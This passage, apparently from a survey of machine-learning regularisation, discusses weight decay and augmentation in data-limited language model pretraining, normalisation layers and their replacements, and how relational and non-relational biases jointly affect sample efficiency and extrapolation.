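| Diffusion, 0.1 | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
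| Ordinary, 0.8–1.6 | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 |
| Diffusion, 0.8–1.6 | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |
| Ordinary, 0.8–1.6, with masked copies | 3.47 | 3.40 | 3.33 |

At 257 million parameters and with weak weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.60, which was 0.28 lower than the ordinary model's. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 for the diffusion model and 3.42 for the ordinary model. The diffusion figure is only an upper limit on that model's true loss, so this result doesn't show that the ordinary model is better. Xu and colleagues also tuned the ordinary model's learning rate and number of epochs, so weight decay doesn't account for all of its improvement. The diffusion model's drop from 3.60 to 3.48 is better evidence of the effect of weight decay, because they changed nothing else for that model. All the models also used dropout at a rate of 0.1.

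They then gave ordinary models some of the benefit of masking. For each passage, they added the loss on a second copy in which a random share of the tokens, up to half, was masked. In models with 1.4 billion parameters, this lowered the average loss over five runs from 3.347 to 3.317. In models with 72 million parameters, it lowered the loss by about 0.006. They estimate that masking helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text, though it takes more computation per step. The largest gain on a downstream test, ten points on a set of yes-or-no questions, is less impressive than it sounds because the model without masking had scored 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

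In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared masking with other kinds of augmentation. They trained a model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens, and continued each run until its loss on new text had started to rise.

| Change to the training text | Lowest loss | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
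| Mask 15% of the tokens | 3.910 | 28 |
| Replace 15% with random tokens | 3.841 | 28 |
| Reverse half the passages | 3.910 | 32 |
| Sometimes predict a token up to five places ahead | 3.870 | 60 |
| Replace 5%, reverse half and predict ahead | 3.805 | 68 |

Random replacement worked better than masking, perhaps because a mask marks which tokens are missing, while the model has to detect a wrong token from the context. Combining methods didn't always help. Replacing 15% of the tokens and also predicting ahead gave 3.995, hardly better than no augmentation, probably because too many of the tokens needed for the harder predictions were wrong.

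These gains are much larger than the roughly 0.02 that Xu and colleagues got from masking at 257 million parameters. This is probably because Chen and colleagues used a weight decay of only 0.033, which left more overfitting for augmentation to prevent. Their experiment shows that augmentation can replace some missing regularisation, but it doesn't show how much augmentation would add to a well-tuned model.

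### How repetition changes the best strength

The benefit of a regulariser depends strongly on how often the model sees each example. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) varied the number of epochs and found that runs needed little weight decay at first, but much more as the number of epochs grew large. The best value reached 1.6 for a model with only 30 million parameters.

The best strength of weight decay doesn't depend on the number of epochs alone. Xu and colleagues also tuned their ordinary models on larger collections of text. The table gives the best weight decay, with the number of epochs in brackets.

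| Unique tokens | 72 million parameters | 257 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.4 (32) | 1.6 (16) | 3.2 (16) |
| 200 million | 0.2 (64) | 0.8 (16) | 1.6 (16) |
| 400 million | 0.1 (64) | 0.4 (32) | 0.8 (32) |

With four times as much text, the best weight decay was a quarter as strong, even though the models made twice as many passes through the text. Larger models needed stronger weight decay on the same text, which makes sense because they can memorise more of it.

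The best weight decay appears weaker on larger datasets partly because it is set per step, and a larger dataset takes more steps to read. For the model with 1.4 billion parameters, the best settings at 100 million and 400 million tokens would both shrink a weight by about 70% in one pass through the data, assuming the full learning rate and no other updates. A weight therefore keeps its size only if gradients from the data restore it during each pass.

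Repeating training data doesn't always make more weight decay useful. Kim and colleagues continued training Llama 3.2 3B, a language model, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Repeating the text helped, but extra weight decay did not. One plausible reason is that weight decay pulls every weight towards zero, including those that hold what the model has already learned from other text.

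## Normalisation layers

Normalisation layers control the size of a network's activations, and they also change how weight decay works.

### Batch and layer normalisation

Batch normalisation and layer normalisation apply the same formula to an activation x:

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta.$$

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of a group of activations, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are learned separately for each unit. Batch normalisation groups the activations of one unit across all examples in the mini-batch. Layer normalisation, which Ba, Kiros and Hinton introduced in *Layer Normalization* (2016), groups the activations of all units in a layer for one example. In a transformer, each token counts as a separate example.

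The table shows both methods applied to a layer with three units and a batch of three examples, with γ = 1, β = 0 and ε left out.

| Example | Activations | After batch normalisation | After layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | −1.22, 0, −1.22 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| B | 2, 4, 6 | 0, 1.22, 0 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| C | 3, 0, 9 | 1.22, −1.22, 1.22 | −0.27, −1.07, 1.34 |

Batch normalisation standardises each column, which holds one unit's activations across the batch. The first unit's activations are 1, 2 and 3, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.82, so they become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Layer normalisation does the same calculation along each row, which holds one example's activations across the layer's units.

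Batch normalisation removes each unit's mean and spread over the batch. If one unit's activations are always three times another's, the two units' outputs are identical after normalisation. The network can restore the difference by learning a suitable scale γ and shift β for each unit.

Layer normalisation discards the mean and spread of each example's activations. If one example's activations are twice another's, the two become identical after normalisation. The learned scale and shift, γ and β, can't restore the difference because they are the same for every example. Ioffe and Szegedy decided against normalising within single examples for this reason.

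Most openly available language models released since 2023 use a variant called RMSNorm, according to *Bug or Feature$^2$* (2026). RMSNorm divides the activations by their root mean square and doesn't subtract the mean.

### Scale invariance and the effective learning rate

Suppose batch normalisation follows a unit with weight vector **w**. Doubling **w** doubles the unit's activations, but it also doubles their mean and standard deviation, so the normalised output stays the same. With layer normalisation, the output stays the same if all the layer's weights double. In both cases, the loss depends on the direction of the weights but not on their length.

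This affects the size of the training steps. If the weight vector **w** is twice as long, it has to move twice as far to have the same effect on the loss, so the gradient is half as large. Suppose **w** has length 1, the gradient has length 0.4 and the learning rate is 0.1. The step is then 0.04, or 4% of the length of **w**. If **w** has length 2, the gradient is 0.2 and the step is 0.02, or 1% of the length of **w**. Doubling the length of **w** therefore cuts the relative step to a quarter, and the effective learning rate is proportional to $\eta/\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2$.

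Without weight decay, the effective learning rate keeps falling. Since changing the length of **w** has no effect on the loss, the gradient **g** is always at right angles to **w**. By Pythagoras' theorem, each step then adds $\eta^2\lVert\mathbf{g}\rVert^2$ to the squared length of **w**. Weight decay removes approximately $2\eta\lambda\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2$ per step. When the two balance, the relative step is

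$$\frac{\eta\lVert\mathbf{g}\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert} = \sqrt{2\eta\lambda},$$

which is the effective learning rate given in *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019). With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, each step moves **w** by 1% of its length. Making weight decay four times as strong raises this to 2%.

With normalisation, weight decay doesn't make the function simpler, because the network computes the same function with smaller weights. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017) concludes that weight decay has no regularising effect when combined with normalisation, and instead acts through the effective learning rate. Transformers normally contain normalisation layers, so some of the benefit of strong weight decay on repeated text may have come from its influence on the effective learning rate.

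However, real networks are only approximately scale-invariant. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) points out that added constants, residual connections and the lack of normalisation after the last layer all break the invariance.

### Why networks train faster

Ioffe and Szegedy designed batch normalisation to reduce what they called internal covariate shift. Whenever the early layers of a network change, the distribution of inputs to the later layers changes too, and the later layers have to adjust. Fixing the mean and variance of those inputs was supposed to reduce the need for this adjustment.

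They tested batch normalisation on ImageNet with an Inception network:

| Network | Initial learning rate | Steps to reach 72.2% | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0015 | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| With batch normalisation | 0.0015 | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| With batch normalisation and other changes | 0.0075 | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| With batch normalisation and other changes | 0.045 | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

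The other changes included removing dropout, dividing weight decay by five and shuffling the examples more thoroughly. The original network couldn't use the higher learning rates because, at 0.0075, its weights grew beyond the largest number the computer could represent.

Batch normalisation worked, but a later experiment cast doubt on the idea that it worked by stabilising each layer's inputs. In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) added random noise after each batch normalisation layer, with a mean and variance that changed at every training step. This made the inputs to later layers less stable than in a network without normalisation. The noisy network still trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalisation, and much better than one without any.

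*How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (Santurkar et al., 2018) measured how much a layer's gradient changed when the earlier layers were updated. By this measure, networks with batch normalisation often had more internal covariate shift than networks without it.

Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother. When they took a step along the gradient, the gradient changed almost 100 times less in the normalised network than in the unnormalised one. A larger step is safer if the gradient at its start is still roughly right at its end. This would explain why Ioffe and Szegedy could raise the learning rate so much.

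### Whether normalisation improves generalisation

Faster training doesn't necessarily improve results on new examples. In the ImageNet experiment, batch normalisation alone more than halved the number of training steps but improved the best accuracy by only 0.5 percentage points. Raising the learning rate from 0.0075 to 0.045 added another 1.8 points, so most of the gain in accuracy came from changes that batch normalisation made possible. But Ioffe and Szegedy don't report the training accuracy, so part of the gain could come from a better fit to the training data.

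Batch normalisation may also help by adding noise, since the random make-up of each batch keeps the network from relying on exact activations. When Ioffe and Szegedy shuffled the data so that the same examples no longer always appeared together, accuracy rose by about 1%. This fits the noise explanation, but better shuffling also makes the gradients more varied and could help even without normalisation.

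Layer normalisation treats each example separately, so it adds no noise from the other examples in a batch. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why it might still help generalisation. Normalisation can reduce the Lipschitz constant, which limits how much a network's output can change when its input changes. The reductions multiply across layers, so ten layers that each halved the constant would reduce it by a factor of 1,024. A smaller constant gives a tighter bound on the error, but doesn't guarantee that the error itself will be lower.

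### When normalisation does harm

In a fully connected layer, batch normalisation over two examples always gives −1 and 1 for any unit whose activations differ. The larger activation becomes 1 whether it was 2 or 200. With a single example, every output is 0. Ba and colleagues developed layer normalisation partly for very large models trained across many machines, where batches have to be small.

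After training, batch normalisation uses stored means and variances, which may not suit test data from a shifted distribution. Suppose the first unit has a stored mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.82, and a new sensor doubles its activations from 1, 2 and 3 to 2, 4 and 6. The normalised values are then 0, 2.45 and 4.90, but the later layers were trained on values between −1.22 and 1.22. Ioffe and Szegedy suggested that recomputing the means and variances on the new data might be enough to adapt the network, but left this for future work.

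A recurrent network that stores separate averages for each time step has a related problem. When a sequence is longer than any in training, the network has no averages for the extra steps. Layer normalisation avoids both problems because it computes its statistics from the current example.

Layer normalisation removes the absolute size of activations, which matters in some tasks. For example, if the three activations are the masses of three objects, the total is 6 for A and 12 for B, but no later layer can recover these totals from the layer-normalised values alone. In a transformer, residual connections can carry this information past the normalisation.

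The same loss of information is useful when size is irrelevant. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026), a network made only of attention and layer normalisation easily learned to give the same answer for a three-dimensional object at any scale. This was harder for full transformers because of their residual connections, and training compensated by making the attention outputs larger than the residual vectors.

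### Transformers without normalisation

Layer normalisation is linear in the activations within each token, but the slope differs between tokens. In *Transformers without Normalization*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) plotted inputs against outputs for many tokens together and found that the deeper layers produced an S-shaped curve. About 99% of the points lay in the curve's nearly linear middle section, and the extreme values were squashed.

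They therefore replaced each normalisation layer with a function they called Dynamic Tanh:

$$y = \gamma\tanh(\alpha x) + \beta,$$

where α is a single learned number for the whole layer. With α = 0.5, γ = 1 and β = 0, example A becomes 0.46, 0.76 and 0.91, while B becomes 0.76, 0.96 and 1.00. The two examples remain different, and neither calculation needs a mean or variance.

A large vision transformer scored 83.6% on ImageNet with Dynamic Tanh and 83.1% with layer normalisation. Zhu and colleagues also trained language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. With Dynamic Tanh, the models' training losses were within 0.01 of those with RMSNorm and their average scores on 15 tasks were the same, although the starting value of α needed tuning. Training broke down when the tanh was removed and α was kept. In preliminary tests, Dynamic Tanh also worked poorly as a replacement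 for batch normalisation in older convolutional networks.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, searched for a better function. The functions that worked best were bounded, roughly centred on zero, responsive to small inputs, and always rising or always falling. The winner, Derf, uses the error function, an S-shaped curve that levels off sooner than tanh. They also measured the loss on the training data after training, without augmentation or other random changes:

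| Model | Measure | Layer normalisation | Dynamic Tanh | Derf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, base | Training loss | 0.262 | 0.271 | 0.268 |
| | Test accuracy | 82.3% | 82.5% | 82.8% |
| Vision transformer, large | Training loss | 0.203 | 0.208 | 0.207 |
| | Test accuracy | 83.1% | 83.6% | 83.8% |
| GPT-2 | Training loss | 2.948 | 2.982 | 2.970 |
| | Validation loss | 2.94 | 2.97 | 2.94 |

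Layer normalisation fitted the training data best in every case, but Derf matched or beat it on new data. In these models, then, layer normalisation helped optimisation more than generalisation. Chen and colleagues suggest that a fixed function like Derf acts as a regulariser because it can't adapt to the statistics of each token.

If so, its value should depend on the amount of data, as dropout's does. In *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, Verma (2026) trained language models with 64 million parameters for 5,000 steps on different amounts of text. The table gives the validation loss.

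| Training tokens | Layer normalisation | Dynamic Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 9.38 | 6.82 |
| 10 million | 4.26 | 4.51 |
| 50 million | 3.67 | 4.39 |
| 118 million | 3.63 | 4.31 |

Dynamic Tanh helped only on the smallest dataset, where the models trained for about 160 epochs without dropout. The model with layer normalisation had memorised the data, so other regularisers might have helped just as much. On 118 million tokens, adding dropout of 0.5 to the model with layer normalisation gave a loss of 4.30, almost the same as with Dynamic Tanh.

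Regularisation doesn't explain all of these results. With 1 million tokens, the benefit disappeared in models with 354 million parameters or more, even though larger models can usually memorise more. Some of the harm on larger datasets came from slower learning. After 10,000 steps on 118 million tokens, the gap had shrunk from 0.68 to 0.36. All these models trained on far less text than is usual for their size, so the results don't contradict those of Zhu and colleagues.

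The optimiser also affects how RMSNorm and Derf compare. Abouzeid (2026), in *Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?*, trained billion-parameter models for 1,000 steps with AdamW, a standard optimiser, or Muon, a newer one that made the weights grow about twice as fast. With AdamW, the validation loss was 3.88 for RMSNorm and 4.19 for Derf. With Muon, it was 3.32 for RMSNorm and 4.29 for Derf. RMSNorm divides out the growth in activations that larger weights cause, but Derf doesn't. In one deep layer, 83% of Derf's outputs were stuck near their limits under Muon, compared with 10% under AdamW. Lowering the starting value of α from 0.5 to 0.3 removed about 80% of the gap between Derf and RMSNorm under Muon.

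The exact normalisation formula seems to matter less than keeping activations within a usable range. *LENS* (Liu, Ullah and Kumar, 2026) replaced layer normalisation with a tiny network that computes one multiplier and one shift for each token. A vision transformer trained this way scored 80.18% on CIFAR-10, compared with 80.33% for the original, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

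Trained transformers may not need normalisation. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni and Schaeffer (2025) removed every normalisation layer from all the GPT-2 models with a little further training, and the loss rose only slightly. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaced all 25 normalisation layers of a similar model with fixed multipliers and shifts. This raised the loss by 0.0087, though the extra training may have hidden part of the increase.

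A trained network can compute nearly the same function without layer normalisation, so as an inductive bias it seems to act mainly by changing which solutions gradient descent can reach, and how quickly. According to *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026), the last normalisation layer also limits how much the model's outputs grow during training. Once a model predicts the right token, it can lower its training loss further just by making its outputs larger.

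## The two kinds of bias tested against each other and together

On some simple tasks, it is provable that no combination of activation function, dropout, weight decay and normalisation can make up for a fully connected network's lack of relational structure. There are also tasks on which a network succeeds only with suitable biases of both kinds, relational and non-relational.

### The rotation argument

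A fully connected network can represent anything a convolutional one can, so the architecture alone can't explain why it needs more data. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient Than Fully-Connected Nets?*, looked for the explanation in architecture and training together. Their proof relies on the same rotational symmetry as the patch-task bounds on locality and weight sharing.

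Suppose that we apply the same rotation R to every input, in both training and testing. The first layer of a fully connected network uses an input **x** only through the product **Wx**. If we also replace **W** with **W**R⁻¹, then

$$(\mathbf{W}R^{-1})(R\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{x}.$$

The hidden units receive the same numbers as before, so the rest of the network computes the same output, whatever its depth or activation function.

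Training preserves this correspondence between the original weights and the rotated ones:

- Gaussian starting weights have no preferred direction, so a rotated set of weights is exactly as likely as the original set.
- When the inputs and weights rotate together, the gradient rotates with them. Each update, with or without momentum, therefore gives a rotated version of the weights it would have given before.
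- An L2 penalty, which is the usual form of weight decay, depends on the sum of squared weights, and rotation doesn't change this sum.

A linear unit with two weights is enough to check the second point. Suppose it starts with weights (0.2, 0.4) and trains on the input (1, 0) with a target of 1. It predicts 0.2, so its error is 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.5, one step of gradient descent on half the squared error changes the weights to (0.6, 0.4), and the unit then predicts 1 for the new input (1, 1).

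A quarter turn maps (a, b) to (−b, a). The starting weights become (−0.4, 0.2) and the training input becomes (0, 1). The unit again predicts 0.2, and the step changes its weights to (−0.4, 0.6). The new input becomes (−1, 1), and the unit predicts 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 for it, as before.

A fully connected network trained like this therefore performs equally well on the original data and on any rotated version.

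In the simplest task that Li and colleagues describe, each input has d numbers, all zero except one, which is 1 or −1. The label is the sign of that number. With d = 4, the input (0, 0, −1, 0) has the label −1. A convolutional filter of width one, followed by a sum over all positions, has only one weight to learn. Once that weight is positive, the network labels the input correctly wherever the nonzero number appears.

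If a fully connected network trains on fewer than d/2 examples, at least half of the positions are zero in every training input. If position 7 is one of them, flipping the sign of the seventh number in every input leaves the training set unchanged. The rotation argument also covers reflections like this one, so the network must treat a 1 and a −1 at position 7 alike. Their labels are opposite, so it is wrong half the time. At least half of all test inputs have their non-zero number at a position that was always zero in training, so the error is at least 25%, even with 499 examples when d = 1,000.

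In Li and colleagues' main theorem, the input is 2d independent Gaussian numbers, and the label depends on whether the first d or the last d have the larger sum of squares. They proved that a fully connected network trained as above needs on the order of d² examples to get its error below a certain fixed level, while the number a two-layer convolutional network needs doesn't grow with d.

The d² arises because a learner unaffected by rotation of its inputs must be able to learn every rotated version of the task. Specifying a rotation in d dimensions takes d(d − 1)/2 numbers, or 4,950 for d = 100, and each label provides only one bit of information. The convolutional network has four numbers to learn.

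That convolutional network suits the task unusually well because its activation function squares each input and its pooling adds up exactly the two halves that the label compares. Its success therefore depends on a non-relational choice as well as a relational one. Squaring wouldn't remove the fully connected network's disadvantage, because the lower bound holds for any activation function.

Li and colleagues also trained more ordinary networks, including some with batch normalisation. For photographs from CIFAR-10, the task was to decide whether the first colour channel had a larger sum of squares than the second. The convolutional networks consistently did better on both these photographs and random inputs.

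### Regularisers and optimisers that escape the theorem

The d² bound doesn't apply to every training method. The L1 penalty, which is the sum of the weights' absolute values, depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the weights (1, 0) by 45° gives about (0.71, 0.71) and raises the penalty from 1 to about 1.41. Adam, a widely used optimiser, also depends on the axes because it scales each weight's step using only that weight's past gradients.

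These methods still treat all orderings of the input numbers alike, and Li and colleagues proved a weaker bound from this fact. In their task, the input is a ring of d pixels, two of them white, and the network has to decide whether the white pixels are next to each other or have one black pixel between them. Any learner that treats all pixel orderings alike needs at least d/10 examples to get its error down to 25%, which is 100 examples when d = 1,000. A suitable two-layer convolutional network that fits nine examples has at least a 99% chance of being right on all inputs.

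Adam and L1 penalties don't help with the one-hot task either. Flipping the sign of one input number changes neither the penalty nor the size of Adam's steps, so the 25% error remains.

The theorem's conditions seem to cover dropout and batch normalisation when they act on hidden units, although this is a deduction and the theorem names neither. Li and colleagues allow random updates, provided that rotation doesn't change their probabilities. The hidden units receive the same numbers after a rotation, so dropping units at random or normalising their activations has the same effect. The deduction doesn't extend to dropout on the input numbers, because rotation mixes them. But input dropout treats all orderings of the inputs alike, so the weaker bound should still apply.

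By similar reasoning, data augmentation can avoid both bounds, because an engineer who shifts an example uses knowledge of how the inputs are arranged. In the one-hot task, shifting one positive and one negative example to every position produces all 2d possible inputs.

The theorems concern tasks chosen to make the gap provable, but in CIFAR-10 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, weight decay also did little to close the gap on real photographs.

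### A task with a known symmetry

*Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) compares a built-in symmetry with weight decay on a task whose symmetry is known exactly. Each input is a point at angle θ in a ring-shaped region of the plane, and its label depends on whether cos(nθ) is positive. With n = 12, the ring has 24 sectors of 15 degrees with alternating labels, so rotating a point by 30 degrees moves it two sectors along and keeps its label the same. The number of such rotations, n, is the order of the symmetry group.

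The experiment used five versions of a small network, each with 1,185 parameters:

- The plain network classifies each point directly.
- The symmetric network averages its output over all n equivalent positions of each point.
- The wrong-symmetry network does the same, but turns the points by 0.7 times the correct angle.
- The weight decay network is the plain one with an L2 penalty.
- The augmented network sees all n correctly turned copies during training but only the original point in testing.

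Adly trained each version on sets of 50 to 6,400 examples, each set twice the size of the last. The table gives the smallest training set with which at least three of five runs reached 80% accuracy. A dash means no training set was large enough.

| Order n | Symmetric | Plain | Weight decay | Wrong symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 800 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| 6 | 100 | 800 | 800 | 3,200 |
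| 8 | 200 | 1,600 | – | 6,400 |
| 12 | 400 | 6,400 | – | – |

At order 12, the symmetric network needed 400 examples and the plain one 6,400, a ratio of 16. The symmetry theorems for kernel methods suggest a ratio of about 12, but the experiment could only measure ratios that were powers of two. The symmetric network processes 12 copies of every example, which roughly cancels the computation saved by needing fewer examples.

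Weight decay gave no gain at any order, and at orders 8 and 12 the network with weight decay never reached the target. Adly had chosen the decay strength to make the weights about as large overall as those of the symmetric network, and didn't tune it for accuracy. The result is good evidence that the symmetric network's advantage didn't come from smaller weights, but a different decay strength might still have helped.

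The wrong-symmetry network averages over as many copies as the symmetric one and uses as much computation, but it needed at least 16 times as many examples at every order in the table. At order 12, it turns points by 21 degrees instead of 30. A point in the middle of a positive sector then lands in a negative one, so the network averages over points with opposite labels.

Adly also concludes that the wrong symmetry is worse than no symmetry. The table supports this, but the statistical evidence is weaker. The analysis estimates how the saving in data, relative to the plain network, changes as the order grows. A rate of 1 means that doubling the order doubles the saving. The rate was 1.28 for the right symmetry and −0.77 for the wrong one. The 95% interval for the difference between the two symmetries excludes zero, but the interval for the wrong symmetry alone runs from −1.93 to 1.48, which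 includes zero.

**Augmentation with averaging.** The augmented network never reached the target at order 3 or above in the main experiment. In a smaller rerun, Adly also averaged the augmented network's outputs over the turned copies at test time. Its accuracy was then identical to the symmetric network's after every epoch in all 245 pairs of runs, and both needed 1,600 examples to reach the target at order 12.

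The match arises because the augmented network's loss depended on its average output over all the copies, so with the same averaging at test time it performs exactly the same calculation as the symmetric network. It probably did so badly without the averaging because training required only the average to be right, not the output for each copy. Ordinary augmentation compares each copy's output with the label separately, so this failure is only weak evidence against ordinary augmentation.

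The equivalence also depends on averaging only the final outputs. It wouldn't hold for networks that keep track of orientation in their internal layers, such as those of Hölzl and colleagues.

In the rerun, the plain network needed 3,200 examples at order 12, only twice as many as the symmetric network. The estimated rate of about 0.5 was uncertain, as an interval that allows for variation between runs went from −0.63 to 1.72, which includes zero. The rate also depended on the target accuracy, falling from 0.96 at 70% to 0.14 at 85%.

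A further repeat, with more closely spaced training set sizes but only three orders, gave a rate of −0.82, with an interval from −4.82 to 1.71 that was too wide to be conclusive. Adly chose this way of measuring the rate after seeing the first results, and describes the study as exploratory. The direction of the benefit agrees with theory, but the sixteenfold saving at order 12 is not a reliable estimate.

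### Extrapolation with ReLU networks

In these tests, the training and test examples came from the same distribution. A network may also have to extrapolate, or make predictions outside the range of its training data. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) showed that the activation function strongly influences how the network extrapolates, even when the network has the right relational structure.

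Xu and colleagues first studied fully connected ReLU networks. Outside the training data, the output of such a network soon becomes linear along any straight path away from the origin. They proved this for extremely wide two-layer networks. In experiments with other depths and widths, a linear fit explained more than 99% of the variation in the outputs.

Suppose a ReLU network learns y = x² from examples between −1 and 1. The slope of the curve at x = 1 is 2. If the network continues at that slope, it predicts 5 at x = 3, where the correct answer is 9. More examples between −1 and 1 would not correct this error.

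Linear functions are the favourable case for extrapolation, but the training data still have to cover every direction. For example, a single ReLU unit, max(0, x), fits y = x perfectly on positive examples but predicts 0 at x = −2. Xu and colleagues proved that a very wide two-layer network learns a linear function everywhere if it has enough examples in all directions from the origin. In their experiments, errors were much larger when some input coordinates were always positive, always negative or constant in the training data.

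Networks with other activation functions extrapolated well when the activation resembled the target function. Tanh networks could extrapolate a tanh curve if the training range was wide enough. Two-layer networks with a squaring activation could extrapolate quadratic functions, but four-layer ones failed because repeated squaring produces higher powers.

### Finding the shortest path

Extrapolation is harder to explain for graph networks, because some of them work on much larger graphs than those in training even though the task isn't linear. One such task is to find the length of the shortest path from a starting node to every other node. The Bellman–Ford algorithm solves it by repeating the update

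$$d_k(u) = \min_{v}\,\big[d_{k-1}(v) + w(v,u)\big],$$

where $d_k(u)$ is the shortest distance to node u using at most k edges, v runs over u and its neighbours, and w(v, u) is the length of the edge between them (zero if v is u itself).

Suppose that four towns have the following roads: S to A is 2 kilometres, S to B is 5, A to B is 1 and B to C is 3. After one step from S, the known distances are 0 for S, 2 for A and 5 for B, while C is still at infinity. The next step compares the routes to B:

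| Last town before B | Distance to that town | Road to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | ∞ | 3 | ∞ |

The smallest total is 3, so the distance to B falls from 5 to 3. The same step gives C a distance of 5 + 3 = 8, because it still uses the old value for B. One step later, C gets the correct distance of 3 + 3 = 6.

A message-passing network has nearly the same form. If each node takes the minimum of its incoming messages, the learned function only has to add a distance and a road length. Addition is linear, so a ReLU network can learn it in a way that also works for longer distances and larger graphs.

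If each node adds up its messages instead, the learned functions have to compute the minimum. For routes of 5 and 3 kilometres, one approximation is $-\ln(e^{-5} + e^{-3})$, which gives 2.87. But exponentials and logarithms are curved, and a ReLU network can approximate them only within its training range.

The experiments supported this explanation. Xu and colleagues tested graph networks on graphs with new sizes, structures, edge lengths and node attributes. The networks that took minimums extrapolated well, and those that used sums did not. The choice mattered much less on graphs similar to the training set. Both kinds of network pass messages along the same edges, reuse the same functions and ignore the order of the neighbours, so these relational biases alone did not determine how well the networks extrapolated.

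The results also depended on the training graphs. In a related task, which was to find the largest number of neighbours of any node, a network that took the maximum over nodes succeeded only if the training graphs were varied enough. Errors were higher after training on rings, where every node has two neighbours. For shortest paths, errors were higher when the training graphs had very few or very many edges.

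An engineer can also put the non-linear part into the input. The gravitational pull of one body on another depends on its mass and on the inverse square of the distance between them. Networks that received only masses, positions and velocities extrapolated poorly to new masses and distances. Xu and colleagues computed the mass-and-distance term in advance and supplied it as an attribute of each edge. The network only had to add up these terms and scale them, and it extrapolated better. However, the engineer has to know most of the formula already.

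### Adding a sparsity penalty

Taking minimums makes Bellman–Ford easy to represent, but other settings of the weights might fit the same training graphs. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, used a non-relational bias to rule those out. Their loss is

$$\text{average error} + \eta \times \text{number of non-zero parameters},$$

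where η sets the strength of the sparsity penalty.

To perform K steps of Bellman–Ford, a network with L message-passing layers, whose learned functions have m layers each, needs mL + mK + K non-zero parameters. If L, m and K are all 2, it needs 10. A small set of training graphs, mostly simple chains, can be constructed so that no network with fewer non-zero parameters fits them. Any network that fits them with exactly mL + mK + K non-zero parameters has to carry out Bellman–Ford.

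The guarantee also covers nearly optimal networks. If the loss is within a small enough ε of its minimum, every predicted distance is within a fraction Mε of the result of K Bellman–Ford steps, where M is the number of node distances in the training set. With M = 50 and ε = 0.0001, the error is at most 0.5% on a graph of any size.

The theorem doesn't prove that training will find such a network. Gradient descent can't directly minimise the number of non-zero parameters, since that number changes only in jumps, so Nerem and colleagues used an L1 penalty instead. The networks trained this way reached a low loss and extrapolated. In the proof, the relational bias (the minimum and the shared functions) lets the network represent the right algorithm with few non-zero parameters, and the sparsity penalty selects that algorithm from the solutions that fit.

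### Tuning classic graph networks

When researchers compare relational designs, differences in the non-relational settings can distort the result. Graph transformers, which use attention to connect every node to every other, had often beaten classic message-passing networks at classifying nodes. Luo, Shi and Wu (2024), in *Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines*, suspected poor tuning had held the classic networks back.

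One study tuned normalisation, dropout, residual connections, depth, width and learning rate in three classic graph neural networks, and retrained graph transformers with the same hyperparameter search. A classic network came first on 17 of the 18 datasets.

The exception was Roman-Empire, where the nodes are words from a Wikipedia article and the edges join consecutive or grammatically linked words. Even there, tuning raised the accuracy of the graph convolutional network (GCN) from a previously reported 73.69% to 91.27%, close to the best transformer's 92.66%.

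Luo and colleagues then removed one component at a time. The table gives scores in per cent (accuracy, except for the protein network, which uses a ranking measure). GraphSAGE is another of the classic networks.

| Dataset and network | Tuned | No normalisation | No dropout | No residual connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics (co-authors), GCN | 97.46 | 97.16 | 97.30 | 96.56 |
| Roman-Empire (words), GCN | 91.27 | 90.53 | 85.10 | 74.84 |
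| Pokec (social network), GCN | 86.33 | 85.21 | 84.47 | 79.59 |
| Proteins, GraphSAGE | 82.21 | 77.42 | 80.52 | 81.75 |

Dropout helped in every row, by 0.2 to 6.2 points. Normalisation mattered most on the protein network, which has 132,534 nodes and nearly 40 million edges. Luo and colleagues found that normalisation generally made little difference on small graphs, and suggest that large graphs need it because their nodes vary more.

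The largest drop, 16 points on Roman-Empire, came from removing residual connections. Luo and colleagues explain that graphs like this one need deeper networks, which are hard to train without residual connections. These connections may also help for a relational reason. A GCN multiplies a node and its neighbours by the same weights, which is poorly suited to graphs where linked words often belong to different classes. In the version tested, the residual connection gives the node's own vector a separate set of weights, so the network can distinguish a word from its neighbours.

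The results for GraphSAGE, which has separate weights for the node itself by design, support this explanation. On Roman-Empire, it already scored 85.74% before tuning, and it did best without residual connections. The gain for the GCN is therefore probably due to a better relational bias as well as easier training.

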